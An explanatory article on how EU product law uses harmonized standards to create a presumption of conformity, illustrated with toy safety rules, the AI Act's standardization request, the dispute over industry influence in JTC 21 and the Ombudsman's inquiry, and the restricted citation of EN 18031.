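# Presumption of conformity through harmonized standards in EU product law

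## How EU product law uses technical standards

European Union law sets requirements that many products must meet before firms may sell them, but leaves much of the engineering detail to technical standards, which are documents where experts set out agreed specifications and test methods. Under the presumption of conformity, if a firm builds its product to a standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has listed in the EU's Official Journal, national authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The firm may also show compliance in some other way. Laws of this type cover toys, lifts, radio equipment and pressure vessels, and in 2024 the EU extended the method to artificial intelligence.

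### From detailed directives to essential requirements

EU product law came to rely on technical standards because the earlier method of lawmaking was slow. Under what officials now call the Old Approach, a product directive (an EU law that member states write into their national law) contained every technical and administrative requirement for its product. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on this body of law, attributes this detail to the practice of national authorities, which wrote detailed rules because they did not trust firms on health and safety. Until 1986 every member state also had to agree to each text. In March 1985 the British trade minister, Paul Channon, told Parliament that technical harmonization had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W*, 1985). That December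 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, explained in a written answer that objections from one or two member states frequently held up common technical standards (Hansard, *HC Deb 09 December 1985 vol 88 c419W*, 1985). Once agreed, such detailed directives had to be amended whenever the technology changed.

Part of the solution came from the Court of Justice. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about a French liqueur that Germany would not admit, the Court held that a member state could keep out another member state's goods only if they failed "essential requirements". The European Commission reads the judgment as making most of the detail in EU product law unnecessary, because lawmakers had no reason to harmonize minor requirements if failing them could not justify a ban.

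On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), in which national ministers adopt EU law, turned that reasoning into a legislative technique called the New Approach. Legislation would contain only the essential requirements that products must meet, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Those specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. A producer who chose another way would have to prove conformity. The Council made the system conditional on the standards offering a real guarantee of quality with regard to the essential requirements, and on public authorities keeping their responsibility for safety on their own territory.

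An essential requirement therefore sets a binding result without prescribing how to achieve it. The Council wanted the wording to be precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let certification bodies assess products against the requirement even when no standard existed. The legislators repeated both demands in 2008. This precision matters because if nobody can apply a requirement without a standard, the standard becomes compulsory in practice, whatever its legal status.

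By the European Commission's count, the technique led to about 27 directives, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products. The 27 cover whole families of products or kinds of hazard, so a few texts opened up entire sectors. The Commission says the technique fits only where lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough for common requirements, and the hazards are suited to standardization. Cars, food and cosmetics stayed under the Old Approach, according to *The 'New Approach'*, an explanatory page by CEN, one of the European standards bodies.

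### What the 2008 and 2012 laws added

Inspectors in one country needed more than requirements and standards to trust products from another. Someone also had to check the products and supervise those doing the checking. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer, alone or with an outside body, shows that a product meets the law. Where the law requires an outside body, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an independent organization (often a private company) that a member state has designated for the work and notified to the Commission. Later, in what is called market surveillance, national authorities inspect products already on sale.

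The New Legislative Framework of 2008 put these pieces into a common form through two main acts. Regulation 765/2008 created a legal basis for market surveillance and for accreditation, the official check on whether testing and certification bodies are competent. A separate regulation of 2019 has since replaced its rules on market surveillance. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is a template for future product laws. It contains standard definitions, duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, criteria for notified bodies, and a menu of conformity assessment procedures, or "modules", from which legislators choose according to risk. The modules range from the manufacturer controlling its own production to a notified body examining the design and assessing the firm's whole quality system. The Decision records a political commitment by the EU institutions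 to draft product laws on this pattern, though they may depart from it where a sector gives them good reason, and it has no direct legal force over firms.

Regulation 1025/2012 defines a harmonized standard as a European standard that a recognized body has adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonization law. The recognized bodies are CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The regulation also sets out how the Commission requests and assesses such standards, and how member states and the European Parliament may object to one. The European Commission points out that the definition does not mention the Official Journal, so a standard can be "harmonized" and still give no presumption of conformity. The presumption begins only when the standard is cited, meaning that its reference is published in the Journal.

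### One toy, from requirement to inspection

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009) covers products for play by children under 14, such as a stuffed rabbit for two-year-olds. Its general requirement is that toys must not endanger the safety or health of users or other people when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". An annex adds particular requirements for each type of hazard. For example, a toy must not be a dangerous flammable element in the child's surroundings, but this requirement does not specify which fabric a manufacturer should use.

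Under the same directive, the manufacturer must analyze seven kinds of hazard before selling the rabbit, including mechanical, chemical, fire, hygiene and radioactivity hazards, and assess how far a child might be exposed to them. For the rabbit, loose eyes, splitting seams and burning fur matter more than radioactivity.

Then it looks for standards that deal with those hazards. The EN 71 series covers toys. EN 71-1, on mechanical and physical properties, is listed first in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/740* (2023), the list of cited toy standards. EN 71-1 has a chapter on toys for children under 36 months, which includes a clause on soft-filled toys. EN 71-2 deals with fire and turns the broad legal aim into requirements a laboratory can measure. According to the catalog entry in iTeh's *M/589*, it specifies which flammable materials no toy may contain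 and how certain toys must perform when a tester applies a small source of ignition.

SGS's *EN 71 Toy Standards to be Revised in 2025* (2025), a notice from a testing company, reports that CEN published the current edition of EN 71-2 in December 2020 and that the edition was cited on 16 November 2021. For the roughly eleven months in between, a manufacturer that fully followed the new edition received no presumption of conformity from it.

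After testing, the manufacturer completes the conformity assessment. For toys, as in some other sectors, the procedure depends on the use of standards. The manufacturer may carry out the assessment itself if it has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must examine a specimen of the toy. The manufacturer also compiles a technical file containing the hazard analysis and evidence of how it dealt with each risk, and signs a declaration of conformity stating that it has demonstrated that the toy meets the requirements. It may put the CE mark on the toy only after completing these steps.

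The European Parliament and Council stressed in 2008 that a manufacturer who affixes the CE mark declares that the product conforms to all applicable requirements and takes full responsibility for that. The mark does not mean that a public authority has approved the product, though shoppers easily misread it. If the manufacturer carried out the conformity assessment itself, it's possible that nobody outside the company has examined the product.

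After a toy goes on sale, inspectors can take one off the shelf and test it. The manufacturer must keep the technical file and the declaration of conformity for ten years after placing the toy on the market, and must give a national authority the documents proving conformity if it makes a reasoned request. If the manufacturer has reason to believe the toy does not conform, it must correct the fault at once, or withdraw or recall the toy. If the toy poses a risk, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the toy.

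A new toy regulation will replace the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, but most of its rules apply only from 1 August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The regulation keeps the presumption of conformity almost word for word, as the copy of the text in EduVerse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* shows.

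### What the presumption does and where it stops

Article 13 of the 2009 toy directive applies when a toy conforms to harmonized standards, "or parts thereof", whose references appear in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that the toy meets the requirements covered by those standards or parts, but only those requirements.

Use of the standard is voluntary. Only the essential requirements are binding, and they apply whether or not a manufacturer follows the standard. A manufacturer may instead use a national or international standard or its own specification, but must then explain in more detail in the technical file how that solution satisfies each requirement, perhaps with a deeper risk assessment or a gap analysis. The presumption changes who has to produce the evidence. If a manufacturer followed the cited standard, it can point to the standard and its test results, and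 an authority that doubts the product must find something wrong with it. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to demonstrate conformity from the start.

The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Many harmonized standards cover only some of a law's requirements, and an annex to the standard usually shows which ones. Intertek, another testing company, notes that EN 71-1 gives no presumption of conformity with the general safety requirement for wave rollers, which are ride-on toys that a seated child steers and propels with the feet. A manufacturer that fully complies with the relevant clause still has to prove by other means that the toy is safe. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German commission on occupational safety and standardization, warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect. No standard can replace the hazard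 analysis, which comes first because the manufacturer has to know its product's risks before it can tell whether the standard deals with them.

Finally, the presumption is rebuttable, meaning that evidence can defeat it. The Council included this in the 1985 design through a safeguard clause. A member state that finds a product dangerous must act against it even if the product carries a proper attestation of conformity. The state must then tell the European Commission whether the product met no standard, the manufacturer applied a standard wrongly, or the standard itself was inadequate. When a member state justifiably acts against a product that complies with a harmonized standard, the Commission accepts responsibility for opening an objection against the standard, which can end the presumption for everyone who relies on it.

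The presumption of conformity is distinct from certification, though people often confuse the two. A certificate of conformity with a standard usually means that an outside body found that the firm had applied the standard in full. To gain the presumption, a firm needs to apply only the provisions that relate to the legal requirements, and it may not need an outside body at all. A firm certified to an international ISO standard can still lack the presumption, even if the European standard has nearly the same text, because the presumption attaches only to the European version cited in the Official Journal. That version may contain technical changes, and it is the only one that shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. The firm must also have applied the cited standard, not just named it in the declaration of conformity.

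The presumption of conformity concerns the requirements of product law and what public authorities must accept, and it does not give a manufacturer immunity from liability. If someone injured by a toy sues, the court must decide whether a defective product caused the damage. Under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. (A 2024 directive replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.) A court could therefore find a toy rabbit defective even though its maker had followed EN 71 throughout. A good compliance file may help the maker's case, but Article 13 provides no defense against the claim.

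### The AI Act's two groups of duties

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies this framework to software, whose behavior is harder to specify than a physical property such as flammability. Some of its duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and border control, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The provider is the firm that develops such a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must manage risks over the system's lifetime, govern the training data, keep documentation and logs, give instructions to the organizations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark.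 The EU has since changed the dates from which these duties apply. Other duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Providers of these models must document them, inform those firms about their capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A general-purpose model as such needs neither a CE mark nor a notified body.

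## Who requests and writes a harmonized standard

The AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figure or method of measurement. Harmonized standards should supply such details. The European Commission requests the standards, and two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. Their members, the national standards bodies, vote on the text, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the standards.

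### From the request to the published text

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must consult the standards bodies and the stakeholder organizations that the EU funds to take part in standardization before it issues a request. A committee of member-state representatives then gives an opinion on the draft, and a negative opinion can block it.

The European Commission has gone through this procedure twice for the AI Act. It issued the first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In February 2024 it announced that it would revise the request, and on 14 January 2025 it gave notice of the new text in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). The final version, M/613, is its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which repealed the first request and took over its subject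 matter.

CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request. They accepted the first one, and the second, under its terms, would have lapsed if they had refused it. Since only three recognized bodies can write harmonized standards, a refusal would leave the Commission with few alternatives.

After acceptance, a technical committee drafts the standards. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, almost two years before the first request. Experts who want to take part apply to their national standards body, which makes the appointments. Working groups do the detailed work. According to the European Commission's written reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, Working Group 2 is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Working Group 1 is an advisory group that, among other tasks, tries to keep the different standards coherent.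 The groups work by consensus, so determined opposition can delay a text long before anyone votes on it.

The wording of a draft determines what a provider must do to claim the presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a provider "should" test a hiring system on applicants of different ages, it can skip the test and still meet the standard. The drafters also label each clause as normative, meaning part of what the standard prescribes, or as informative. In Annex ZA, they map the clauses to the articles of the law they cover.

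Commission officials attend these meetings as observers. By early 2026 seven of them had registered with JTC 21, five from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote and write none of the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. According to the Commission, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

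The Commission maintains that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the drafters follow the correct procedure and the text matches the law. But its comments probably carry more weight than an ordinary observer's, because the drafters know that the Commission will later decide whether to cite their work.

The Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which sits above JTC 21, oversees the whole program of standards and can change a committee's priorities. On 30 September 2025 the board postponed all new AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, although it acknowledged that some met a market need. The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

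The public enquiry is the first formal opportunity for outsiders to read and comment on a draft. When the working group has finished its text, the national standards bodies make it available in their own countries and collect comments from anyone with an interest. A trade union in Portugal, for instance, would comment through the Portuguese body. The committee then deals with the comments and may have to rewrite parts of the draft.

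The national bodies then hold a formal vote, which a draft must pass to become a European standard. Individual experts and the companies that employ them have no vote at this stage. Since a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request and whether to adopt the resulting standards. In October 2025, as one of several measures against delay, CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote if the national bodies had already voted to approve the draft during the enquiry.

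Once CEN and CENELEC have ratified a standard, the national bodies publish and sell it, and the Commission assesses whether to cite it.

### What the Commission asked for

Both requests cover the same ten topics. The second updates the first to match the final text of the AI Act and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request was adopted. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The table shows the provision each topic supports and the document assigned to it in JTC 21's work program as of late 2025. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

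| Topic in the request | AI Act provision | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping through logs | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1, with prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
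| Accuracy | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

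For six of the ten topics (datasets, logs, transparency, human oversight, robustness and quality management), the specific instructions add almost nothing to the law. The European Commission asked only for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant provision. The general part of the request refers to special requirements on human oversight for particular sectors, but the section on human oversight contains none. The drafters must therefore work out for themselves, for example, what a person overseeing a border-control system needs to see on the screen, or how much time that person needs to overrule it.

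The request gives more detail on the remaining topics. It defines risk as the Act does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and calls for a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. On cybersecurity, the drafters must take account of the requirements in the EU's 2024 regulation on products with digital elements. The conformity assessment standards must cover both providers that check their own systems and those that use an outside body.

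Accuracy receives the most attention in the request. The standards must require providers to choose and declare measures of accuracy, and to validate them reliably. Where justified, the standards must also set out measures and levels of accuracy suited to particular kinds of system. Accuracy here means the system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed. The request distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one way to measure performance. For example, a system for screening job applications may have high statistical accuracy because it agrees with a company's past decisions 95 percent of the time, but still be poor at finding good candidates if the company used to overlook them.

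Every standard must also include, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. The standards must reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on those rights. They must reflect the "state of the art", which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice and which need not include research that is still experimental. They must use a common set of terms and may not contradict the Act's definitions. If a standard only partly covers a requirement, its Annex ZA must state what is missing.

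Objective criteria are hard to combine with standards that apply to every sector. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that define methods and evidence, with separate profiles that set thresholds for each field. The request allows this, since it permits specifications for particular sectors and uses. It also states that the standards cannot address every intended purpose, and that they should at least offer a range of technical solutions from which a provider can choose. A provider that follows such a standard would still have to justify some of its choices.

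Regulation 2026/1744 has since added a request for joint standards to Article 40(2) of the AI Act, which governs the Commission's requests.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17

CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with the international standards organizations ISO and IEC that let them develop standards in parallel or adopt international ones, so JTC 21 did not have to write everything from scratch. An obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which specifies a management system for organizations that develop or use AI. Many companies would have liked a single system to meet the requirements of both their international customers and EU law.

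The Commission concluded that the standard could not support Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. Its main objection, explained in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), was that ISO understands risk as risk to the organization, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission later added that the two management systems have different overall objectives.

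Whether a company manages risks to itself or risks to other people can change what it does. If a company's hiring system wrongly rejects qualified applicants with disabilities, the risks to the company are lost contracts, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If few applicants ever find out why they were rejected, those risks may look small, and the company could reasonably decide to accept them. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 does call for organizations to assess their systems' effects on individuals and society, but that assessment feeds into a process built around the organization's own objectives.

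JTC 21 therefore prepared a separate European standard, EN 18286. The European Commission still expects some international standards other than ISO/IEC 42001 to be compatible with EU law, partly because European experts helped to write them. The 2025 request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC texts if these are consistent with the Act's definitions and objectives.

Bisconti and Galisai would go further and have European standards import international clauses wherever possible, because this avoids conflicting demands on companies that sell worldwide and helps supporting tools develop faster. They accept that European drafters must write their own text where EU law has no international counterpart. ISO/IEC 42001 shows how hard it is to separate the two cases. Many of its requirements, such as documented responsibilities and internal audits, would be useful under the Act, but they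 serve a different goal.

### How many of the drafters come from industry

The request leaves so much open that the experts in JTC 21 make decisions that go beyond engineering. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Her letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, opened an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying.

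Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that the bodies writing Europe's AI standards lean heavily towards the technology industry. In the accompanying press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), the group's researcher Bram Vranken objected that the Commission had delegated public policy to a private body, and that "Big Tech is effectively setting its own rules for AI standards".

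The group identified 143 members of JTC 21. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) put the corporate share at 55 percent, including consultancies, according to the group's questions to the Commission. Academics made up 16 percent and civil society 9 percent.

In its answers of 8 January 2025, the European Commission initially acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It noted that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, well above the group's total, but it had no official breakdown.

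Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. The inclusiveness task group in JTC 21 had launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about the nationality, gender and interests of the people in the working groups. The Commission said the results showed that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

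The two counts cover different people. The campaign group's 143 people were at most about 70 percent of the registered experts, so the remaining 60 or more could have changed the balance in either direction. The questionnaire went to the working groups, but the Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many people answered. A survey about diversity may well attract more replies from civil society than from company engineers. The full results are on an online platform that only participants and a limited number of Commission officials can access.

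The two counts also classify people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies. The questionnaire had a category for independents, but the Commission did not explain who belonged to it. A self-employed consultant who advises technology companies could therefore count as corporate in the first count and independent in the second. This difference could decide whether companies and consultancies have a majority. They made up 55 percent of the 143 people, or about 79, and would lose their majority if eight were reclassified.

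Timing may also explain part of the gap, since the questionnaire came at least two months after the campaign group's count and new experts join all the time. The evidence for an industry majority at the start of 2025 is still stronger than the questionnaire's, because the Commission, which could see the list of registered members, agreed with its critics on that point. The questionnaire might show that the balance has since shifted, but it is difficult to rely on without a response rate and a definition of "independent".

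Neither count shows that large technology companies control the committee. The 55 percent includes consultancies and would include small companies as well as large ones. Company experts may also disagree with each other, for example when one firm sells AI systems and another buys them.

A count of members is a rough guide to influence because it records an organization as present whatever its role. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads Working Group 2, where experts draft some of the most important texts. ANEC, the European consumer organization for standardization, has experts in every working group. ECOS, an environmental coalition, also participates, but the European Commission says it seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

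How much a participant can do depends partly on money and time. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants for specific projects. These sums cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission concedes that such organizations still struggle with how long the process takes and how much it costs to take part. A large company can more easily pay a specialist to attend meetings for several years.

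Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to JTC 21 holding a plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, with the Irish standards body as co-host. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue themselves, and that the next plenary was at the university in Bath. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of a conflict of interest, though a company that offers rooms also gains some goodwill.

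### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's decision

Outsiders cannot settle the argument over numbers because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership list of JTC 21. The committee's internal platform lists each expert's name and appointing national body, but not the expert's employer. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting outside the official minutes should not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. Working documents circulate only among the cooperating bodies. Even the inclusiveness newsletter, which ETUC created to inform the public, refers readers to their national standards body for details of any draft, because all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

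In its complaint of 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission would publish the drafters' affiliations and require consultants to name their clients. Minutes and working documents would become public, and membership would have to balance different interests.

The legal argument for these demands starts from rulings in which the Court of Justice treated harmonized standards as part of EU law. The group reasoned that if a standard is law, the public should be able to see who writes it and how. The European Commission answered that a standard has legal effects only after citation, so neither a draft nor the minutes of the meetings where experts discussed it are part of EU law. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

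The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21 the same rule would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This objection is convincing against a ban on conflicts of interest but weaker against disclosure, because a committee can keep its industry experts and still publish the names of their employers.

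The Commission's position on the documents was less consistent. In August 2025 it refused a request for agendas and minutes, saying that the responsible department did not receive them directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But in January it had explained that CEN and CENELEC upload the minutes, with the names of those present, to the internal platform after each meeting. Five officials in the AI Office unit that follows JTC 21 have access to the committee's folders there, so they could apparently read at least some of the minutes, although the Commission did not regard itself as holding them.

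The Ombudsman also questioned the Commission's January 2025 statement that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. She found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final texts, but insisted that the standards bodies remained responsible for the technical content.

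By April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thought several matters had become clearer, including how the Commission monitored JTC 21 and what it had done to widen participation. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that the Court had ordered access only to finished and approved standards. It had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

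Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. She also found that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU legislation should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made suggestions.

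Two days later the European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. Any change to their confidentiality rules would have to come from the organizations themselves, pressure by the Commission or new legislation.

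## How a standard gains and loses legal effect

A finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has checked its text and cited it. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the citation. These decisions carry more legal weight now that the Court of Justice has ruled that cited standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

### How the Commission assesses a standard

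Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) sets two tests. The Commission and the standards bodies together assess whether a document complies with the original request. The standard must also satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover, and if it does, the Commission must publish the reference "without delay". A standard on human oversight could cover every topic in the request and still be too weak for the law, for example if a system could pass without anyone being able to stop it. The regulation sets no deadline for the assessment itself, so a waiting provider benefits from the duty to publish "without delay" only once the Commission has reached a favorable conclusion.

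The Commission can hire outside experts, known as HAS consultants, to check standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had decided to use its own staff for standards under the AI Act. The AI Office will check them with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The officials will use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed on for the consultants, so drafters can learn the criteria before they write.

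Some of the criteria are meant to keep drafters from changing the law. A standard's requirements must be coherent with EU legislation, and it should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. If a standard for hiring systems defined which applicants count as affected by a decision, its drafters would be settling a question that belongs to legislators and courts. If it copied the Act's provision on human oversight word for word, a provider would learn nothing from it beyond what the Act already says.

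The text must also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. An instruction to test a hiring system on "a suitable sample of applicants" would probably fail, since a provider could pick a sample on which its system does well. A clause that specified the sample's size and how to draw it would be more likely to pass. Tests must be appropriate and reproducible, so that someone can verify compliance objectively. Two laboratories can hold the same flame to the same toy fur and compare results, but an AI system may give different answers to the same input. A reproducible test for an AI system might therefore have to specify the number of runs and how much variation to accept.

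Finally, under the checklist, a standard should set requirements for the design and properties of the product, not for the firm or its competence and resources. For example, it could require a system to log every rejected application, but it should not require the provider to employ three engineers with doctorates. This criterion suits toys and lifts better than it suits some parts of the AI Act. Article 17 regulates how a provider organizes its work, so a quality management standard for that article has to place requirements on the firm. The Commission has since cited such a standard, EN 18286, so it cannot have applied the criterion literally.

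### The review of February 2025

The Commission first used the checklist on the AI standards when it reviewed the drafts in February 2025. In comments that the drafters received in early March, it criticized the drafts' lack of precision, the poor interplay between the standards, their alignment with the AI Act, and the burden they would place on small businesses (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act standard setters' work needs many fixes*).

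Some of these criticisms are hard to address together. A more detailed test leaves less room for arbitrary choices but may cost a small company more. How the standards fit together matters because a provider of a high-risk system needs several at once. If the risk management standard left the acceptable error rate to the accuracy standard, and the accuracy standard referred back to the provider's risk assessment, the provider could follow both and still not know what rate to aim for.

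In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission did not say which drafts had which faults, so it is hard to judge how serious the faults were. The drafts were also unfinished, and the exercise was partly meant to show the experts what the Commission expected. Such early checks have continued. According to ETUC, JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it, with a revised scope, to the Commission before the public enquiry.

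### Citation, restriction and refusal

If the Commission accepts a standard, it adopts an implementing decision that adds the standard's number, title and edition to the list for the relevant law. The standard's text does not appear in the Official Journal. If the Commission refuses, the document remains a European standard that anyone may use, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants, standards often reached it with faults that led to rejection or further revision. If the Commission found the finished AI standards inadequate, it would reconsider whether to write its own specifications.

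The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which removes the presumption for particular clauses or design choices. It did this with EN 18031, a series of three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as smartphones, baby monitors and wireless toys. The EU's radio equipment directive requires certain products to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and privacy, and guard against fraud. Each part of EN 18031 supports one of these requirements. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* cited all three parts on 28 January 2025, about six months before the requirements began to apply, but attached restrictions to each.

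Suppose the maker of the toy rabbit adds a microphone and a Wi-Fi chip so that the rabbit can talk. The rabbit is now radio equipment as well as a toy, and its maker would use EN 18031-1 for network protection and EN 18031-2 for privacy. Both standards let a manufacturer allow the user not to set a password. If the rabbit's maker allows this, the standards give no presumption of conformity with the requirements they support. The maker can avoid this restriction by requiring parents to set a password before the rabbit connects to the internet.

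EN 18031-2 also has clauses on controlling access to toys and childcare products. A manufacturer that applies them without ensuring that a parent or guardian controls access gets no presumption of conformity on privacy. *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, a guide from the trade publication Think WIoT, notes that manufacturers also may not rely on the explanations or examples in any of the three standards to declare conformity. If the rabbit's maker copies an example from the standard, it still has to show that its product meets the requirement.

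The restriction on EN 18031-3, which covers equipment that handles money or other financial assets, is harder to avoid. The standard's criteria for secure software updates list digital signatures, secure communication, access control and other methods. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, explains in a summary that none of these is sufficient on its own where financial assets are at stake. It adds that a manufacturer can avoid the restriction by showing that its product goes beyond the standard. But the notice quoted in *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*, a guide by the wireless module maker Ezurio, contains no such exception and states that the criteria give no presumption of conformity with the fraud requirement. A manufacturer with better security may well meet the law, but it has to prove this in another way.

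As with toys, a manufacturer that cannot rely on cited standards for these requirements must involve a notified body, which takes time and money. If the Commission had refused to cite EN 18031 at all, every manufacturer of an affected product would have needed one. The restrictions let most manufacturers assess their own products and require a notified body only for the doubtful designs. They also make the rule more complicated, since a manufacturer that reads only the standard will not learn which of the standard's options the Commission rejected. The Commission published separate guidance to explain the restrictions, but the guidance is not binding.

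### Formal objections and withdrawal

A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a harmonized standard under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 if it considers that the standard does not fully meet the requirements it aims to cover. It must give the Commission a detailed explanation. Companies, consumer groups and trade unions cannot object directly, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. Before deciding, the Commission consults the committee of national representatives for the relevant law, or other experts if no committee exists, and must notify interested organizations.

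If the Commission has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it, cite it with a restriction or refuse to cite it. It decides under the advisory procedure, in which it must take the utmost account of the committee's opinion but may depart from it. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it can maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation. It must then use the examination procedure, in which a qualified majority of member states can block the decision. Member states therefore have more power over removing a presumption than over refusing a new one. This protects manufacturers that have designed products around a cited standard, but it can also keep a poor standard in place for longer.

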